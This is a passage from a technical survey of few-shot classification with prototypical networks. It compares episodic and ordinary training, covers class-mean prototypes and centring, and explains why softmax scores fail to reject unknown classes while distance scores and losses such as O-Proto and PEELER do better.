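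To find out why, Tian and colleagues gave each training task its own output layer on top of a shared encoder, so the network never had to separate classes from different tasks. Accuracy in 1-shot tests on miniImageNet fell from 62.02% to 58.53%. Learning to separate all the classes therefore seems to improve the embedding, which fits the 2017 finding that more classes per episode help. But it can't be the only thing that makes an embedding good, because a ResNet-50 trained on the same images without labels did about as well in 5-shot tests (73.87% for the better of two such methods) as one trained with labels (73.81%).

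### What an episode leaves out

These experiments change the loss as well as the sampling, so they don't isolate the effect of episodes. Laenen and Bertinetto (2020), in *On Episodes, Prototypical Networks, and Few-Shot Learning*, kept a distance-based loss and removed only the episodes. Their replacement is neighbourhood component analysis, a method from 2004, applied to deep embeddings. For image $i$ in a batch, with embedding $\mathbf{z}_i$ and label $y_i$, the loss is

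$$J_i=-\log\frac{\sum_{j\ne i,\;y_j=y_i}\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\|^2)}{\sum_{j\ne i}\exp(-\|\mathbf{z}_i-\mathbf{z}_j\|^2)}$$

This is the matching network's loss with the squared Euclidean distance, except that every image serves as a query, with all the others as its support set.

An episode with 20 classes, 5 support images and 15 queries per class contains 400 images. Comparing queries only with support images gives 1,500 same-class pairs and 28,500 different-class pairs. Comparing all 400 images with each other gives 3,800 same-class pairs and 76,000 different-class pairs, so the episode leaves out more than half of the possible comparisons.

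Laenen and Bertinetto trained three ResNet-12 networks for each method and always classified with class means. Their "tuned" episodes use the best numbers of classes, support images and queries they found.

| Training | miniImageNet 1-shot | miniImageNet 5-shot | tieredImageNet 1-shot | tieredImageNet 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical, 2017 episodes | 59.78% | 75.42% | 65.80% | 81.26% |
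| Prototypical, tuned episodes | 61.32% | 77.77% | 66.89% | 82.20% |
| Ordinary classification | 62.16% | 78.33% | 66.67% | 81.57% |
| Neighbourhood loss | 62.55% | 78.27% | 68.35% | 83.20% |

Tuning the episodes closes much of the gap, leaving a difference of 0.5 to 1.5 points. The reported margins of error are about 0.1 points, but they are calculated as if 30,000 test episodes on three networks were independent, so they probably understate the variation between training runs. The neighbourhood loss's practical advantage is larger than its accuracy gain, because it has no episode settings to tune, only a batch size.

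Two further experiments point to the split between support and query images as the cause. When Laenen and Bertinetto kept the split but compared queries with single support images instead of prototypes, 5-shot accuracy fell slightly, so the prototypes were not the cause. Accuracy rose when they removed the split. They also trained with the neighbourhood loss while discarding pairs at random. With the same number of pairs, this loss and the episodic methods performed about equally well, which suggests that episodes add nothing beyond the comparisons they contain.

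In the same study, class means worked well even with encoders trained without prototypes. In 5-shot tests on miniImageNet, encoders trained with the neighbourhood loss reached 78.27% accuracy with class means and 76.93% with the matching network's weighted vote. The advantage of class means was about two points on the other two datasets.

### Where episodic training still has a case

The CUB results are the best remaining argument for episodes. With ResNet-34, prototypical networks beat both ordinary baselines by more than three points in 5-shot tests and by almost five in 1-shot tests (72.94% against 68.00% for the better baseline). But MAML and relation networks, the episodic methods that don't use a fixed distance, scored 67.28% and 69.72% in the 1-shot test. The advantage may therefore come from the distance-based loss rather than from episodes. Laenen and Bertinetto did not run their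 episode-free version on CUB.

Episodic methods also did better on handwriting when they had only one example per class. Chen and colleagues trained on Omniglot without Latin characters and tested on EMNIST, a dataset of digits and English letters. Prototypical networks reached 70.43% accuracy in 1-shot tests, compared with 64.74% for the cosine baseline. With five examples per class, the two were level at 87.04% and 87.31%. Chen and colleagues suspect the baselines overfitted, since the experiment used no image augmentation.

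The case for ordinary classification training is weaker with small encoders. *SimpleShot* (Wang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) combined it with class means and reached 68.98% in 5-shot tests on tieredImageNet with a four-block encoder, compared with 72.69% for a prototypical network. Tian and colleagues got 72.99% from an encoder of that size by using logistic regression and more augmentation, so the deficit isn't inherent in ordinary training.

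When the new classes come from a different kind of data, the evidence favours retraining the classifier. Chen and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders on miniImageNet and tested them on CUB birds. In 5-shot tests, the linear baseline reached 65.57% accuracy, the prototypical network 62.02% and the matching network 53.07%.

Episodes have a separate use in training for rejection, because they readily supply pseudo-unknowns. None of the accuracy comparisons above bears on that.

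### How spread within classes limits accuracy

Cao and colleagues use a lower bound on accuracy to explain why the number of shots should match between training and testing. For a query from class $a$ and one rival class $b$, let $\alpha$ be the squared distance to $b$'s prototype minus the squared distance to $a$'s. The network is right when $\alpha>0$. Let $\Sigma_c$ be the covariance of embeddings within a class and $\Sigma$ the covariance of the class means $\boldsymbol{\mu}$. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}$, is the sum of the variances over all dimensions.

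With $k$ examples per class, noise adds $(1+1/k)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c)$ on average to both squared distances, so it cancels in the difference. The average of $\alpha$ is $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)$ for any number of examples. More examples only make $\alpha$ vary less around that average. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality converts an average and a variance into a guarantee:

$$P(\alpha>0)\ge\frac{E[\alpha]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(\alpha)+E[\alpha]^2}$$

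Bounding the variance and substituting gives

$$\text{accuracy}\ge\frac{4\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma)^2}{8(1+\frac1k)^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c^2)+16(1+\frac1k)\,\mathrm{Tr}(\Sigma_c\Sigma)+E\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_a-\boldsymbol{\mu}_b\|^4}$$

(The theorem as printed drops $\Sigma$ from the middle term, though the lemma behind it has it.)

If the embedding has 64 dimensions, the class means are Gaussian, and the variance within a class equals the variance between class means in every dimension, the bound is 78% with one example per class, 87% with five and 88% with ten. It cannot exceed 89% with any number of examples. Doubling the variance within classes lowers the one-shot bound by 22 points to 56%, but the ten-shot bound by only 12 points to 76%. The link to training depends on the assumption that training roughly amounts to increasing this bound.

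The bound's numbers are far too pessimistic. In the first one-shot example, the true accuracy is above 99%. With five classes the guarantee is even weaker, because the possible errors against the other four classes add up. A guarantee of 87% against each of them becomes only 48% overall. The bound is useful for predicting the direction of the effects, which the experiments confirm. Cao and colleagues trained encoders with different numbers of shots and found that the ratio of between-class to within-class variance fell as the number of training shots rose, on Omniglot, miniImageNet and tieredImageNet. The embeddings also spread over more dimensions.

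The linear projection meant to correct for a mismatch between training and test shots keeps 60 dimensions. With a four-block encoder trained on 5-shot episodes, it raised 1-shot accuracy on miniImageNet from 44.75% to 50.22%, slightly above the 48.89% of an encoder trained on 1-shot episodes. It raised 10-shot accuracy from 72.36% to 73.29%. Most of the benefit seems to come from discarding dimensions, because the projection gave within-class spread a weight of only 0.001, and standard principal component analysis, which ignores class labels, raised 1-shot accuracy to about 49%.

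### Centring and normalising

Wang and colleagues' SimpleShot has an even simpler correction. It subtracts the average embedding of the training images, $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$, from every support and query embedding and then scales the result to length one:

$$\mathbf{x}\leftarrow\mathbf{x}-\bar{\mathbf{x}},\qquad \mathbf{x}\leftarrow\frac{\mathbf{x}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|}$$

Centring matters because it changes the point from which directions are measured when the points are normalised. Without normalisation, centring moves all points by the same amount and leaves the distances between them unchanged.

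Suppose the training average is (10, 10), classes A and B each have one support example, at (14, 10) and (10, 11) respectively, and the query is (11.2, 10.2). The query is closer to B, at a squared distance of 2.08 against 7.88 for A. Normalising the vectors without centring them still favours B, because all three point in almost the same direction from the origin. Subtracting the training average first puts the query at (1.2, 0.2), A at (4, 0) and B at (0, 1), so the query points in nearly the same direction as A. A is the better answer if direction from the average indicates the class and length mostly reflects other things.

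With a ResNet-18 on miniImageNet, 1-shot accuracy rose from 56.06% with raw embeddings to 60.16% with normalisation and 62.85% with centring as well. 5-shot accuracy rose less, from 78.63% to 79.94% and 80.02%, which may be because averaging five examples already evens out unusual embedding lengths. An encoder trained as a prototypical network gained less than one percentage point in either test, presumably because training had already fitted its embeddings to raw Euclidean distance.

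Logistic regression may still beat class means when there are several examples per class. In Tian and colleagues' tests with five examples per class, it reached 78.31% accuracy, against 69.96% for a nearest-neighbour classifier. That margin probably overstates its lead over class means, because the nearest-neighbour result is so far below SimpleShot's that the classifier seems to have compared inputs with single support images.

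### Several prototypes per class

A mean is a poor summary of a class that forms more than one cluster. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with whole alphabets as classes. The letters of one alphabet look quite different from each other, so their embeddings form separate clusters, and the mean can fall in empty space or among another alphabet's embeddings.

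Their method starts with one mean per class. It then goes through the support examples and starts a new cluster at any example whose squared distance to every existing cluster of its class exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on a learned cluster variance and on how far apart the episode's prototypes are. The method then shares each example among the clusters of its class according to Gaussian densities and recomputes the cluster means. A query's score for a class depends only on the nearest cluster of that class. The method becomes a prototypical network when the threshold is very high and something close to nearest neighbour when it is very low.

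Allowing several prototypes per class, with a learned variance, raised accuracy from 65.2% to 92.0% in 10-way 10-shot tests on alphabets. On miniImageNet, accuracy rose only from 66.1% to 68.1%, and about half of that gain came from the learned variance rather than the extra prototypes. Tian and colleagues' comparison lists the method at 64.7% on miniImageNet, below the original prototypical network's 68.20%. Extra prototypes therefore help when a label covers visibly different things, as a chatbot intent might, but make little difference for ordinary object classes. They also can't help when there is only one example per class. *Mixture-based Feature Space Learning for Few-shot Image Classification* (2020) instead learns several components for each training class, where examples are plentiful.

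### Class means on current encoders

By 2022 the emphasis had shifted to pretraining. *Pushing the Limits of Simple Pipelines for Few-Shot Learning* (2022) pretrained an encoder on external data, trained it further as a prototypical network and, where needed, fine-tuned it on the test task. The choice of pretraining data and architecture mattered most. Fine-tuning mattered when the test images came from a different domain, but it took a lot of computation. Without such a shift, it can make almost no difference. *Adaptive Prototypical Networks* (Gogoi, Tiwari and Verma, 2022) fine-tuned a small encoder on each miniImageNet support set, and 5-shot accuracy went from 63.22% to 63.24%.

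Practitioners now often use a frozen, pretrained encoder instead of training one. DINOv3, a family of image encoders trained without labels, is a common choice. *Label-efficient underwater image classification with logistic regression on frozen foundation model embeddings* (2026) uses an 86-million-weight version whose teacher network learned from about 1.7 billion web images. In *DINOv3* (2025), a linear classifier on the frozen embeddings of the largest version reaches 92.4% on CUB and averages 93.0% over twelve datasets. These results show that the classes are easy to separate, but because the classifiers learn from each dataset's training labels, the results don't show whether five examples are enough to find the boundary.

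A large encoder can still be a poor fit for a task. *Challenging DINOv3 Foundation Model under Low Inter-Class Variability* (2025) tested DINOv3 on fetal brain ultrasound images, where the classes are three very similar cross-sections. The standard version failed badly, but after further pretraining on ultrasound images, the embeddings worked even with the encoder's weights frozen.

*IPEC* (Liao, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports the accuracy of classifying by class means, which it uses as a baseline. Replacing a ResNet-12 with Swin-T, a transformer that takes larger images, raised the baseline's 5-shot accuracy from 79.87% to 84.73% on tieredImageNet but only from 77.90% to 78.11% on miniImageNet. With a vision transformer, the baseline averaged 45.97% over eight 5-way datasets from other domains and got 22.28% on chest X-rays, where guessing gets 20%.

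IPEC improves prototypes during testing. When the network labels a query confidently, meaning that the class probabilities have low entropy and the top class is well ahead of the second, IPEC stores the query under its predicted class. The next time that class appears in a task, IPEC averages the stored queries with the new support examples. It later removes stored queries whose predicted label changes.

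With a ResNet-12 on miniImageNet, this raised 1-shot accuracy from 61.58% to 83.98% and 5-shot accuracy from 77.90% to 84.04%. These are not few-shot results in the usual sense, because the 600 test tasks all draw on the same 20 classes. Each class appears about 150 times and has only 600 photographs to fill about 2,250 query slots. A query can even be compared with a prototype it helped to form. The confidence filters make little difference. In the version that collects queries before testing begins, accuracy is 84.28% without them and 84.79% with them.

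The results are more interesting as an estimate of how accurate class means would be with plentiful examples. If that accuracy is about 85% for this encoder, roughly 23 of the 38 points lost in 1-shot tests come from badly placed prototypes, and the other 15 from the embedding and the nearest-mean rule. With five examples, badly placed prototypes account for only about 7 points, so a better embedding could improve accuracy more than a better estimate of the mean.

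Storing queries suits a chatbot, whose intents stay fixed while messages keep arriving. But in Liao and colleagues' tests, each query belonged to one of the task's classes. In a real stream, if the model confidently assigned an intent to a message that fits none, the message would become part of that intent's prototype.

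## Why does a prototypical network confidently label inputs from unknown classes?

A message that fits no intent can still get a confident label, because the softmax depends only on the differences between the query's squared distances to the prototypes. Take again the two classes with prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 0). The query (1, 0) is close to class A, with squared distances of 1 and 9, and the network gives A a probability of 0.9997. The query (1, 50) is about twelve times as far from either prototype as the prototypes are from each other, so a sensible system would reject it. But its squared distances are 2501 and 2509, which also differ by 8, so the network again gives A a probability of 0.9997.

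### How the distance cancels

Written out, the probability for the far query is

$$p(A)=\frac{e^{-2501}}{e^{-2501}+e^{-2509}}=\frac{e^{-2500}\,e^{-1}}{e^{-2500}\,(e^{-1}+e^{-9})}=\frac{e^{-1}}{e^{-1}+e^{-9}}$$

Only the factor $e^{-2500}$ shows that this query is unusual, and it cancels. It comes from the shared term that Snell and colleagues drop to write the classifier in linear form. Dropping that term doesn't affect the choice between A and B, but the term is the part that grows as a query moves far from every prototype.

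In the mixture interpretation, the densities of the two classes at (1, 50) are proportional to $e^{-2501}$ and $e^{-2509}$. Both are practically zero, but the first is about 3,000 times the second, and Bayes' rule uses only their ratio. So 0.9997 is the probability of A assuming that the query belongs to A or B, and it is not evidence for that assumption.

The problem gets worse with more dimensions. The ResNet-12 encoder in *Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency* (Jeong, Choi and Kim, 2021) outputs 640 numbers, but five prototypes span at most four dimensions. Moving a query in any of the other 636 directions changes all five squared distances by the same amount, so every probability stays the same.

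A strict threshold on the probability barely helps. If the network rejects every query whose highest probability is below 0.9, it rejects only those in a vertical strip about half a unit wide, where the first coordinate is between 1.73 and 2.27. Dividing the distances by a constant doesn't help either. Jeong and colleagues divide the squared distance by 64, which in this example would lower the probability of A to 0.53 for both (1, 0) and (1, 50).

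Unsquared distance helps with the query (1, 50). Its distances to the prototypes are 50.01 and 50.09, a difference of only 0.08, so the probability of A falls to 0.52. But the query (−50, 0), far out on the line through the prototypes, has distances 50 and 54. The difference of 4 gives A a probability of 0.98, the same as for a query at A's prototype.

Willette, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Meta Learning Low Rank Covariance Factors for Energy-Based Deterministic Uncertainty*, give the general formula. For a query on the line through two prototypes, but not between them, the probability of the nearer class is

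$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp(-\|\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_2\|)}$$

where $\boldsymbol{\mu}_1$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_2$ are the prototypes. The position of the query does not appear in it. They present the formula as a property of squared distance, which is a slip, since it holds only for unsquared distance. With squared distance the result is worse, because confidence keeps rising as the query moves away. At (−50, 0), the squared distances are 2500 and 2916, and the probability of B is about $e^{-416}$.

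Willette and colleagues also measured this overconfidence as calibration error, the average gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy. In tests with five classes and five labelled examples per class, a prototypical network's calibration error on queries from classes missing from the support set was 68.50 points on Omniglot and 47.06 on miniImageNet. With one example per class, the miniImageNet error was 33.23, so the extra labelled examples made the network more overconfident about unknown classes.

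### The usual rejection scores

The oldest of the standard scores is the highest softmax probability, which *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel (2017). The system rejects a query when its most likely class has a low probability. A similar score is the entropy of the probabilities, $-\sum_k p_k\log p_k$, which is high when the probability is spread over many classes. Entropy uses all the probabilities, not just the largest, but it is still computed after the cancellation.

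The largest raw logit is a score computed without the softmax. A logit is the number that the softmax exponentiates, which in a prototypical network is the negative distance to a prototype. The largest logit is therefore the negative of the minimum-distance score, which is the smallest distance to any prototype. Both scores keep the absolute distance to the nearest prototype and ignore how close the second-nearest is.

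Two further scores use the margin between the two nearest classes. One is the difference between the two smallest distances, which cancels any amount common to both, as the softmax does. The other is the ratio of the smallest distance to the second smallest.

The table applies these scores to four queries. The probabilities, entropies and differences use squared distance, and the last two columns use plain distance.

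| Query | Highest probability | Entropy | Difference | Largest logit, linear form | Smallest distance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), near A | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 8 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| (2, 0), halfway | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| (1, 50), far to the side | 0.9997 | 0.003 | 8 | 0 | 50.01 | 0.998 |
| (−50, 0), far beyond A | 1.0000 | 0.000 | 416 | 0 | 50 | 0.93 |

Probability, entropy and difference all flag the halfway query but neither of the distant ones. They detect ambiguous queries, such as the close-up of black fur, rather than queries from unknown classes. The smallest distance flags both distant queries, but its value for the halfway query is fairly ordinary.

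The column of zeros shows why the largest-logit score is easy to implement incorrectly. In the linear form of the classifier, class A has zero weights and bias, so its logit is zero for every query. This form drops the term shared by all classes before the softmax. A query at (50, 0) would get a linear logit of 384 for class B, so the score would rank it as the safest query to accept. The two forms give identical probabilities and labels, so a closed-set test would never detect the difference.

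The same applies to the energy score, $-\log\sum_k\exp(\text{logit}_k)$. With negative squared distances as logits, it is a smoothed version of the smallest squared distance. For the query (1, 50), it is 2501 with these logits and about zero with linear logits.

The ratio catches both distant queries, though it also flags the halfway one. Sharma and Mourya (2026), in *Beyond the Simplex*, prove that a score of this kind can accept only a bounded region. Their version divides the smallest distance by the average distance to all the other prototypes, which is the same thing when there are two classes. Let $r$ be the distance to the nearest prototype and $A$ the average distance from that prototype to the others. By the triangle inequality, the average distance from the query to the other prototypes is at most $r+A$, so the score is at least

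$$\frac{r}{r+A}$$

This approaches 1 as the query moves away in any direction. With a threshold $\theta$, every accepted query must lie within $\theta A/(1-\theta)$ of its nearest prototype. In the example $A$ is 4, so a threshold of 0.5 gives a radius of 4. The bound is exact here, since the query (−4, 0) has distances 4 and 8, which puts it exactly at the threshold.

### Probability against distance in tests

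Wang, Vicol and colleagues raised the problem in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Few-Shot Classification* (2019), and Kvinge and colleagues know of no earlier statement of it. The 2019 paper found that a prototypical network's highest softmax probability did poorly at detecting unknown queries, and it proposed the minimum-distance score as one of two replacements. *Effects of Common Regularization Techniques on Open-Set Recognition* (2024) uses the same score outside few-shot work, for classifiers trained on full datasets.

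Jeong and colleagues made the cleanest comparison by applying both scores to the same trained prototypical network. Each test task had five known classes from tieredImageNet and five unknown ones, with 75 queries from each group. The figures are AUROC averaged over 600 tasks.

| Rejection score | 1-shot | 5-shot |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 60.73% | 64.96% |
| Ratio of the two smallest distances | 62.70% | 69.77% |
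| Smallest distance | 72.40% | 79.22% |

Switching from probability to distance adds 11.7 points with one example per class and 14.3 with five. The margins of error are all below one point. Nothing about the network or its labels changes, so the gain is entirely due to information that the softmax had removed. (The ratio figures come from a separate row of results with slightly different closed-set accuracy, so they are a little less comparable.)

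Jeong and colleagues repeated the comparison on six variants of the network that adjust the prototypes to each task. Distance did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, by 1 to 8 points. The exception may be a misprint, since that variant's 5-shot distance result is identical to its 1-shot result, including the margin of error.

In 1-shot tests on miniImageNet, the network labelled 64.01% of known queries correctly, but its probability score separated known from unknown queries with an AUROC of only 51.81%, barely better than the 50% expected by chance. With five examples per class, accuracy rose to 80.09% but AUROC only to 60.39%.

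The probability score can do even worse on unknown inputs from a different source, although these should be easier to reject. In *Supplementary Material of Few-shot Open-set Recognition by Transformation Consistency (2021)*, Jeong and colleagues tested a network trained with Liu and colleagues' method, which uses pseudo-unknowns to discourage confident probabilities. The known classes were birds from CUB, and the unknown classes were general ones from ImageNet. In 1-shot tests, the probability score had an AUROC of 47.97%, slightly below chance. However, a histogram from the same tests showed that the length of the vector of distances to all five prototypes separated known from unknown inputs well.

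Softmax loses the same information when the logits are cosine similarities instead of Euclidean distances. Similarities of 0.9 and 0.5 give the same probabilities as 0.4 and 0.0, although the second query resembles neither class much. Berti and colleagues tested a video classifier with cosine-similarity logits on clips of people handling objects, and found that the largest raw logit consistently beat the highest probability in 1-shot tests. They did not run the comparison on their other classifier, whose logits are negative distances, because logits without fixed limits would need extra tuning to set a threshold. That concern is fair for accuracy at a fixed threshold but doesn't apply to AUROC, which is calculated across all thresholds.

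However, Mehta, Liang and colleagues (2023) found in *HyperMix* that recent out-of-distribution detectors failed to beat simple baselines, such as the highest softmax probability, when labelled examples were few. This result casts doubt on elaborate detectors designed for large datasets more than it supports the softmax, but it shows that how well a score works on large datasets is a poor guide to how well it works on few-shot tasks.

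Distance also has the practical drawback that its typical size depends on the encoder and the task, whereas a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Jeong and colleagues average AUROC over tasks, which doesn't test whether one distance threshold would work for all of them, and they argue in their supplement that the threshold should adapt to each task. A chatbot builder with a fixed set of intents can choose the threshold once, but that threshold may not work for a new support set.

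### When an unknown class lands on a prototype

An AUROC of 79.22% means that in about a fifth of the pairs, the unknown query was closer to its nearest prototype than the known query was to its own. The minimum-distance score doesn't use the softmax, so these errors come from where the encoder places the embeddings.

The training loss doesn't penalize confident labels for inputs from unknown classes. It contains only distances between queries and the prototypes of their own episode, and every query belongs to one of the episode's classes. Over thousands of episodes, training pushes the training classes away from each other. It doesn't push them away from classes it never includes, so inputs from those classes can land anywhere in the embedding space, including on top of a prototype. Kvinge and colleagues also point out that in the standard task, every point in the embedding space except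 the boundaries is a correct location for some class, which leaves no region for queries that belong to none.

The loss doesn't necessarily pull known queries close to their prototypes either. If a query at (1, 50) belongs to class A, its loss is only 0.0003. The gradient with respect to its embedding is horizontal, because both prototypes lie on the horizontal axis, so this episode doesn't move the query down towards its prototype. Other episodes may do so if their prototypes differ in the vertical direction. Training therefore brings known queries closer to their prototypes mainly in directions that separate the training classes, which may not be the directions that matter for a new task.

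In the extreme case, the encoder gives two different inputs the same embedding, which Willette and colleagues call feature collapse. Suppose a Labrador photograph lands exactly on the Newfoundland prototype. Its distance and ratio are both zero, and its probability is as high as it can be. No score computed only from the query's embedding and the support set can separate this Labrador from a Newfoundland with the same embedding. Separating them would require a different encoder, or a score that also uses the image or the network's earlier layers.

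Is this likely in a space with hundreds of dimensions? Sharma and Mourya show that if the embeddings of unknown inputs point in random directions, the rate of false acceptance falls exponentially with the number of dimensions. They use the bound

$$P(\text{cosine with a given direction}\ge t)\le\exp\!\big(-(d-1)t^2/2\big)$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions. With 640 dimensions, the chance that a random embedding has a cosine of even 0.2 with a given prototype is less than 3 in a million. If real unknown classes behaved like this, the minimum-distance score would be almost perfect. An AUROC between 72% and 79% suggests that they don't. A Labrador shares fur, four legs and a lawn with the known breeds, and an encoder that has learned to detect such features will place it near them.

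More known classes also leave less room in the embedding space for unknown inputs. When Jeong and colleagues increased the number of known classes from 5 to 20 and kept the number of unknown classes at 5, AUROC fell for all the methods they tried.

Liu and colleagues expected episodic training to improve the geometry of the embedding space. They argue that an ordinary classifier learns to map each training class to a single point, so distances are meaningful only near those points, and that drawing new classes for every episode keeps the encoder from fitting one particular set. The argument is plausible, but in 2020 even they thought it unclear whether few-shot classifiers could reject unknown classes, and they added a loss for that purpose.

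How well the minimum-distance score works depends heavily on the encoder. In Kvinge and colleagues' 5-way 5-shot tests, its AUROC on CUB was 66.73% with the four-block encoder and 89.2% with a ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, it rose from 67.18% to 88.6% with the same change of encoder. Pretraining probably explains part of the gain, since the ResNet-18 started from weights trained on ImageNet, which includes many birds and everyday objects.

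The same score on the same type of encoder also varies greatly from one dataset to another. Kvinge and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet classes and tested it without further training on other images:

| Test images | AUROC of the smallest distance |
|---|---|
| Fruit | 95.3% |
| ImageNet, other classes | 95.0% |
| Omniglot characters | 85.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.1% |
| Textures | 72.7% |
| Aircraft models | 59.4% |

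The ImageNet figure probably overstates performance, because the starting weights came from training on ImageNet's classes, including those held out for the test. The aircraft figure is more informative. ImageNet has few kinds of aircraft, so an encoder trained on it has little need for the details that distinguish one airliner from another, and it presumably gives different airliner models nearly the same embedding.

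Results outside the few-shot setting support the same conclusion. In *Open Horizons*, distance-based scores did poorly with two standard image encoders, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. With CLIP, an encoder trained to match images with their captions, they gave the highest AUROC, 87.95%, slightly above the energy score's 87.46%. The paper attributes the reversal to tighter clusters in CLIP's embeddings. Sharma and Mourya trained each of their encoders once and then compared up to eleven scores on its embeddings. The ratio score usually did worse than scores based on logits or nearest neighbours, despite its bounded acceptance region, which excludes distant queries but not unknown queries that land inside it.

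Preventing collapse does not stop the softmax from giving unknown inputs confident labels either. Willette and colleagues tested a prototypical network with a constraint on its layers meant to keep different inputs apart. Its 5-way 5-shot calibration error on unknown classes was 69.43 points on Omniglot and 46.76 on miniImageNet, almost the same as without the constraint. Even when an unknown query is far from every prototype, it still gets a confident label if the system uses only the probabilities.

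## Which training losses teach the embedding to reject unknown classes?

If the encoder maps an unknown query onto a prototype, no score computed from its embedding can identify it as unknown, so the encoder must map unknown queries away from the prototypes. Ordinary episodic training does not train the encoder to do this. A direct remedy is to add a loss term that grows when an input from another class is too close to a prototype or is classified too confidently. Most of these losses need pseudo-unknowns, which are inputs that stand in for unknowns during training, but a few use only the known classes.

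### Messages borrowed from other tasks

Tan and colleagues, who described the teleconference bot, built O-Proto by adding two losses to a prototypical network. The bot's builder has no examples of irrelevant messages to train on, but a company that hosts many bots has labelled sentences from all the others. Tan and colleagues trained on 497 tasks from such bots.

At each training step, the program picks one task, say a dentist's booking bot, and draws one message from it as the known query. It also draws 20 support sentences for each of up to five of the bot's intents, including the message's true intent. Then it picks a different task, perhaps a bank's bot, and draws one message as the pseudo-unknown. The bank's message counts as irrelevant because it came from another bot, so no new labels are needed.

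Write $F(x,k)$ for the cosine similarity between the embedding of $x$ and the prototype of class $k$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a known query $x$ with true class $k$ and a pseudo-unknown $u$, the three losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{in}=-\log\frac{\exp(\alpha F(x,k))}{\sum_j\exp(\alpha F(x,j))}$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{ood}=\max\big(0,\;\max_j F(u,j)-M_1\big)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{gt}=\max\big(0,\;M_2-F(x,k)\big)$$

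The first is the usual prototypical loss. The second penalises a pseudo-unknown whose similarity to its nearest prototype is above $M_1$, and the third penalises a known query whose similarity to its own prototype is below $M_2$. Tan and colleagues set $\alpha=10$, $M_1=0.4$ and $M_2=0.8$, and added the three losses with equal weight.

Suppose the known query has similarity 0.7 to its true class and 0.5 and 0.3 to two other classes, and the pseudo-unknown has similarity 0.6 to its nearest class. The softmax gives the true class a probability of 0.867, so the first loss is 0.143. The second loss is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and the third is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1, so the total is 0.443.

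Without the third loss, the encoder could lower the second merely by making every input less similar to every prototype. If all the similarities in the example drop by 0.2, the first loss stays at 0.143, because the softmax ignores a shift common to all classes, and the second falls to zero. The third loss rises from 0.1 to 0.3, which exactly cancels the fall in the second.

The error rates in the table come from models with the same small convolutional encoder, except those in the last row, which come from an ordinary classifier trained only on the new task. "Class error" is the share of inputs from known classes that the model labels incorrectly.

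| Training | Amazon, equal error rate | Amazon, class error | Conversation, equal error rate | Conversation, class error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical loss only | 46.5% | 7.3% | 26.9% | 32.5% |
| With $\mathcal{L}_{gt}$ | 47.8% | 7.4% | 27.6% | 33.3% |
| With $\mathcal{L}_{ood}$ | 24.7% | 9.7% | 24.5% | 30.1% |
| All three losses | 24.0% | 9.1% | 24.1% | 29.6% |
| Ordinary classifier | 47.7% | 34.4% | 26.4% | 76.8% |

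On the Amazon reviews, the plain prototypical network rejects unknown classes little better than chance. Adding the loss on pseudo-unknowns halves its equal error rate but raises class error from 7.3% to 9.1%. The third loss doesn't help by itself and improves on the second by less than a point when combined with it, although Tan and colleagues found that it made results steadier from one training epoch to the next. The test tasks had 100 labelled reviews per class, which is a lot for few-shot classification, but with five per class the equal error rate was still 25.1%.

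The gain on the conversation data is only 2.8 points. Even the ordinary classifier, which mislabels three quarters of the known messages, has an equal error rate of 26.4%. Tan and colleagues attribute the small gain to overlap between tasks, since some of the bots belong to companies in similar businesses.

The gain may be larger on Amazon reviews because the test resembles the training. The unknown reviews in the test come from other product categories, as do the pseudo-unknowns used in training, so the encoder trains on exactly the kind of input it will have to reject. In the conversation test, people labelled the irrelevant messages by hand, and these don't match the pseudo-unknowns in the same way. The gain for a chatbot will probably be closer to the 2.8 points measured on conversations. Replacing the convolutional encoder with a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions,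 helped almost as much, lowering O-Proto's equal error rate on conversations from 24.1% to 22.0%.

At the equal-error threshold, O-Proto with the convolutional encoder still rejected or mislabelled 40.8% of the proper requests in the conversation data, compared with 44.5% for the plain prototypical network.

### Equal probabilities for unknown images

Liu and colleagues call their method PEELER. A training episode contains ten image classes. Five have support examples and queries as usual, and the other five supply only queries, which serve as pseudo-unknowns. For a pseudo-unknown $u$, the extra loss is the negative entropy of the class probabilities:

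$$L_o=\sum_k p(y=k\mid u)\log p(y=k\mid u)$$

The loss is lowest when the network assigns the image the same probability for every known class.

In the earlier example of two classes with prototypes (0, 0) and (4, 0), a pseudo-unknown at (1, 50) gets a probability of 0.9997 for class A and a loss of −0.003. The loss is lowest, at −0.69, everywhere on the vertical line where the first coordinate is 2. Training therefore pushes the embedding sideways towards that line rather than away from the prototypes. A pseudo-unknown at (2, 0), midway between the two prototypes, has the same minimum loss as one at (2, 50).

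This matters because the paper contains two different rejection rules. In one passage, Liu and colleagues reject a query when its highest class probability is small, and the entropy loss trains for that. In another, they reject queries far from the nearest prototype, and they describe unknown queries as those outside every known cluster. The entropy loss doesn't train for that, because it encourages equal distances to the prototypes, not long ones. Liu and colleagues don't make clear which rule produced their few-shot results.

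The loss also has little effect on the worst mistakes, which are pseudo-unknowns that get a very confident label. At (1, 50), where the probability of class A is almost 1, the loss pushes the embedding sideways with a strength of about 0.02. At (1.8, 50), where the probability of A is only 0.83, the push is about 80 times as strong.

### A separate distance for each class

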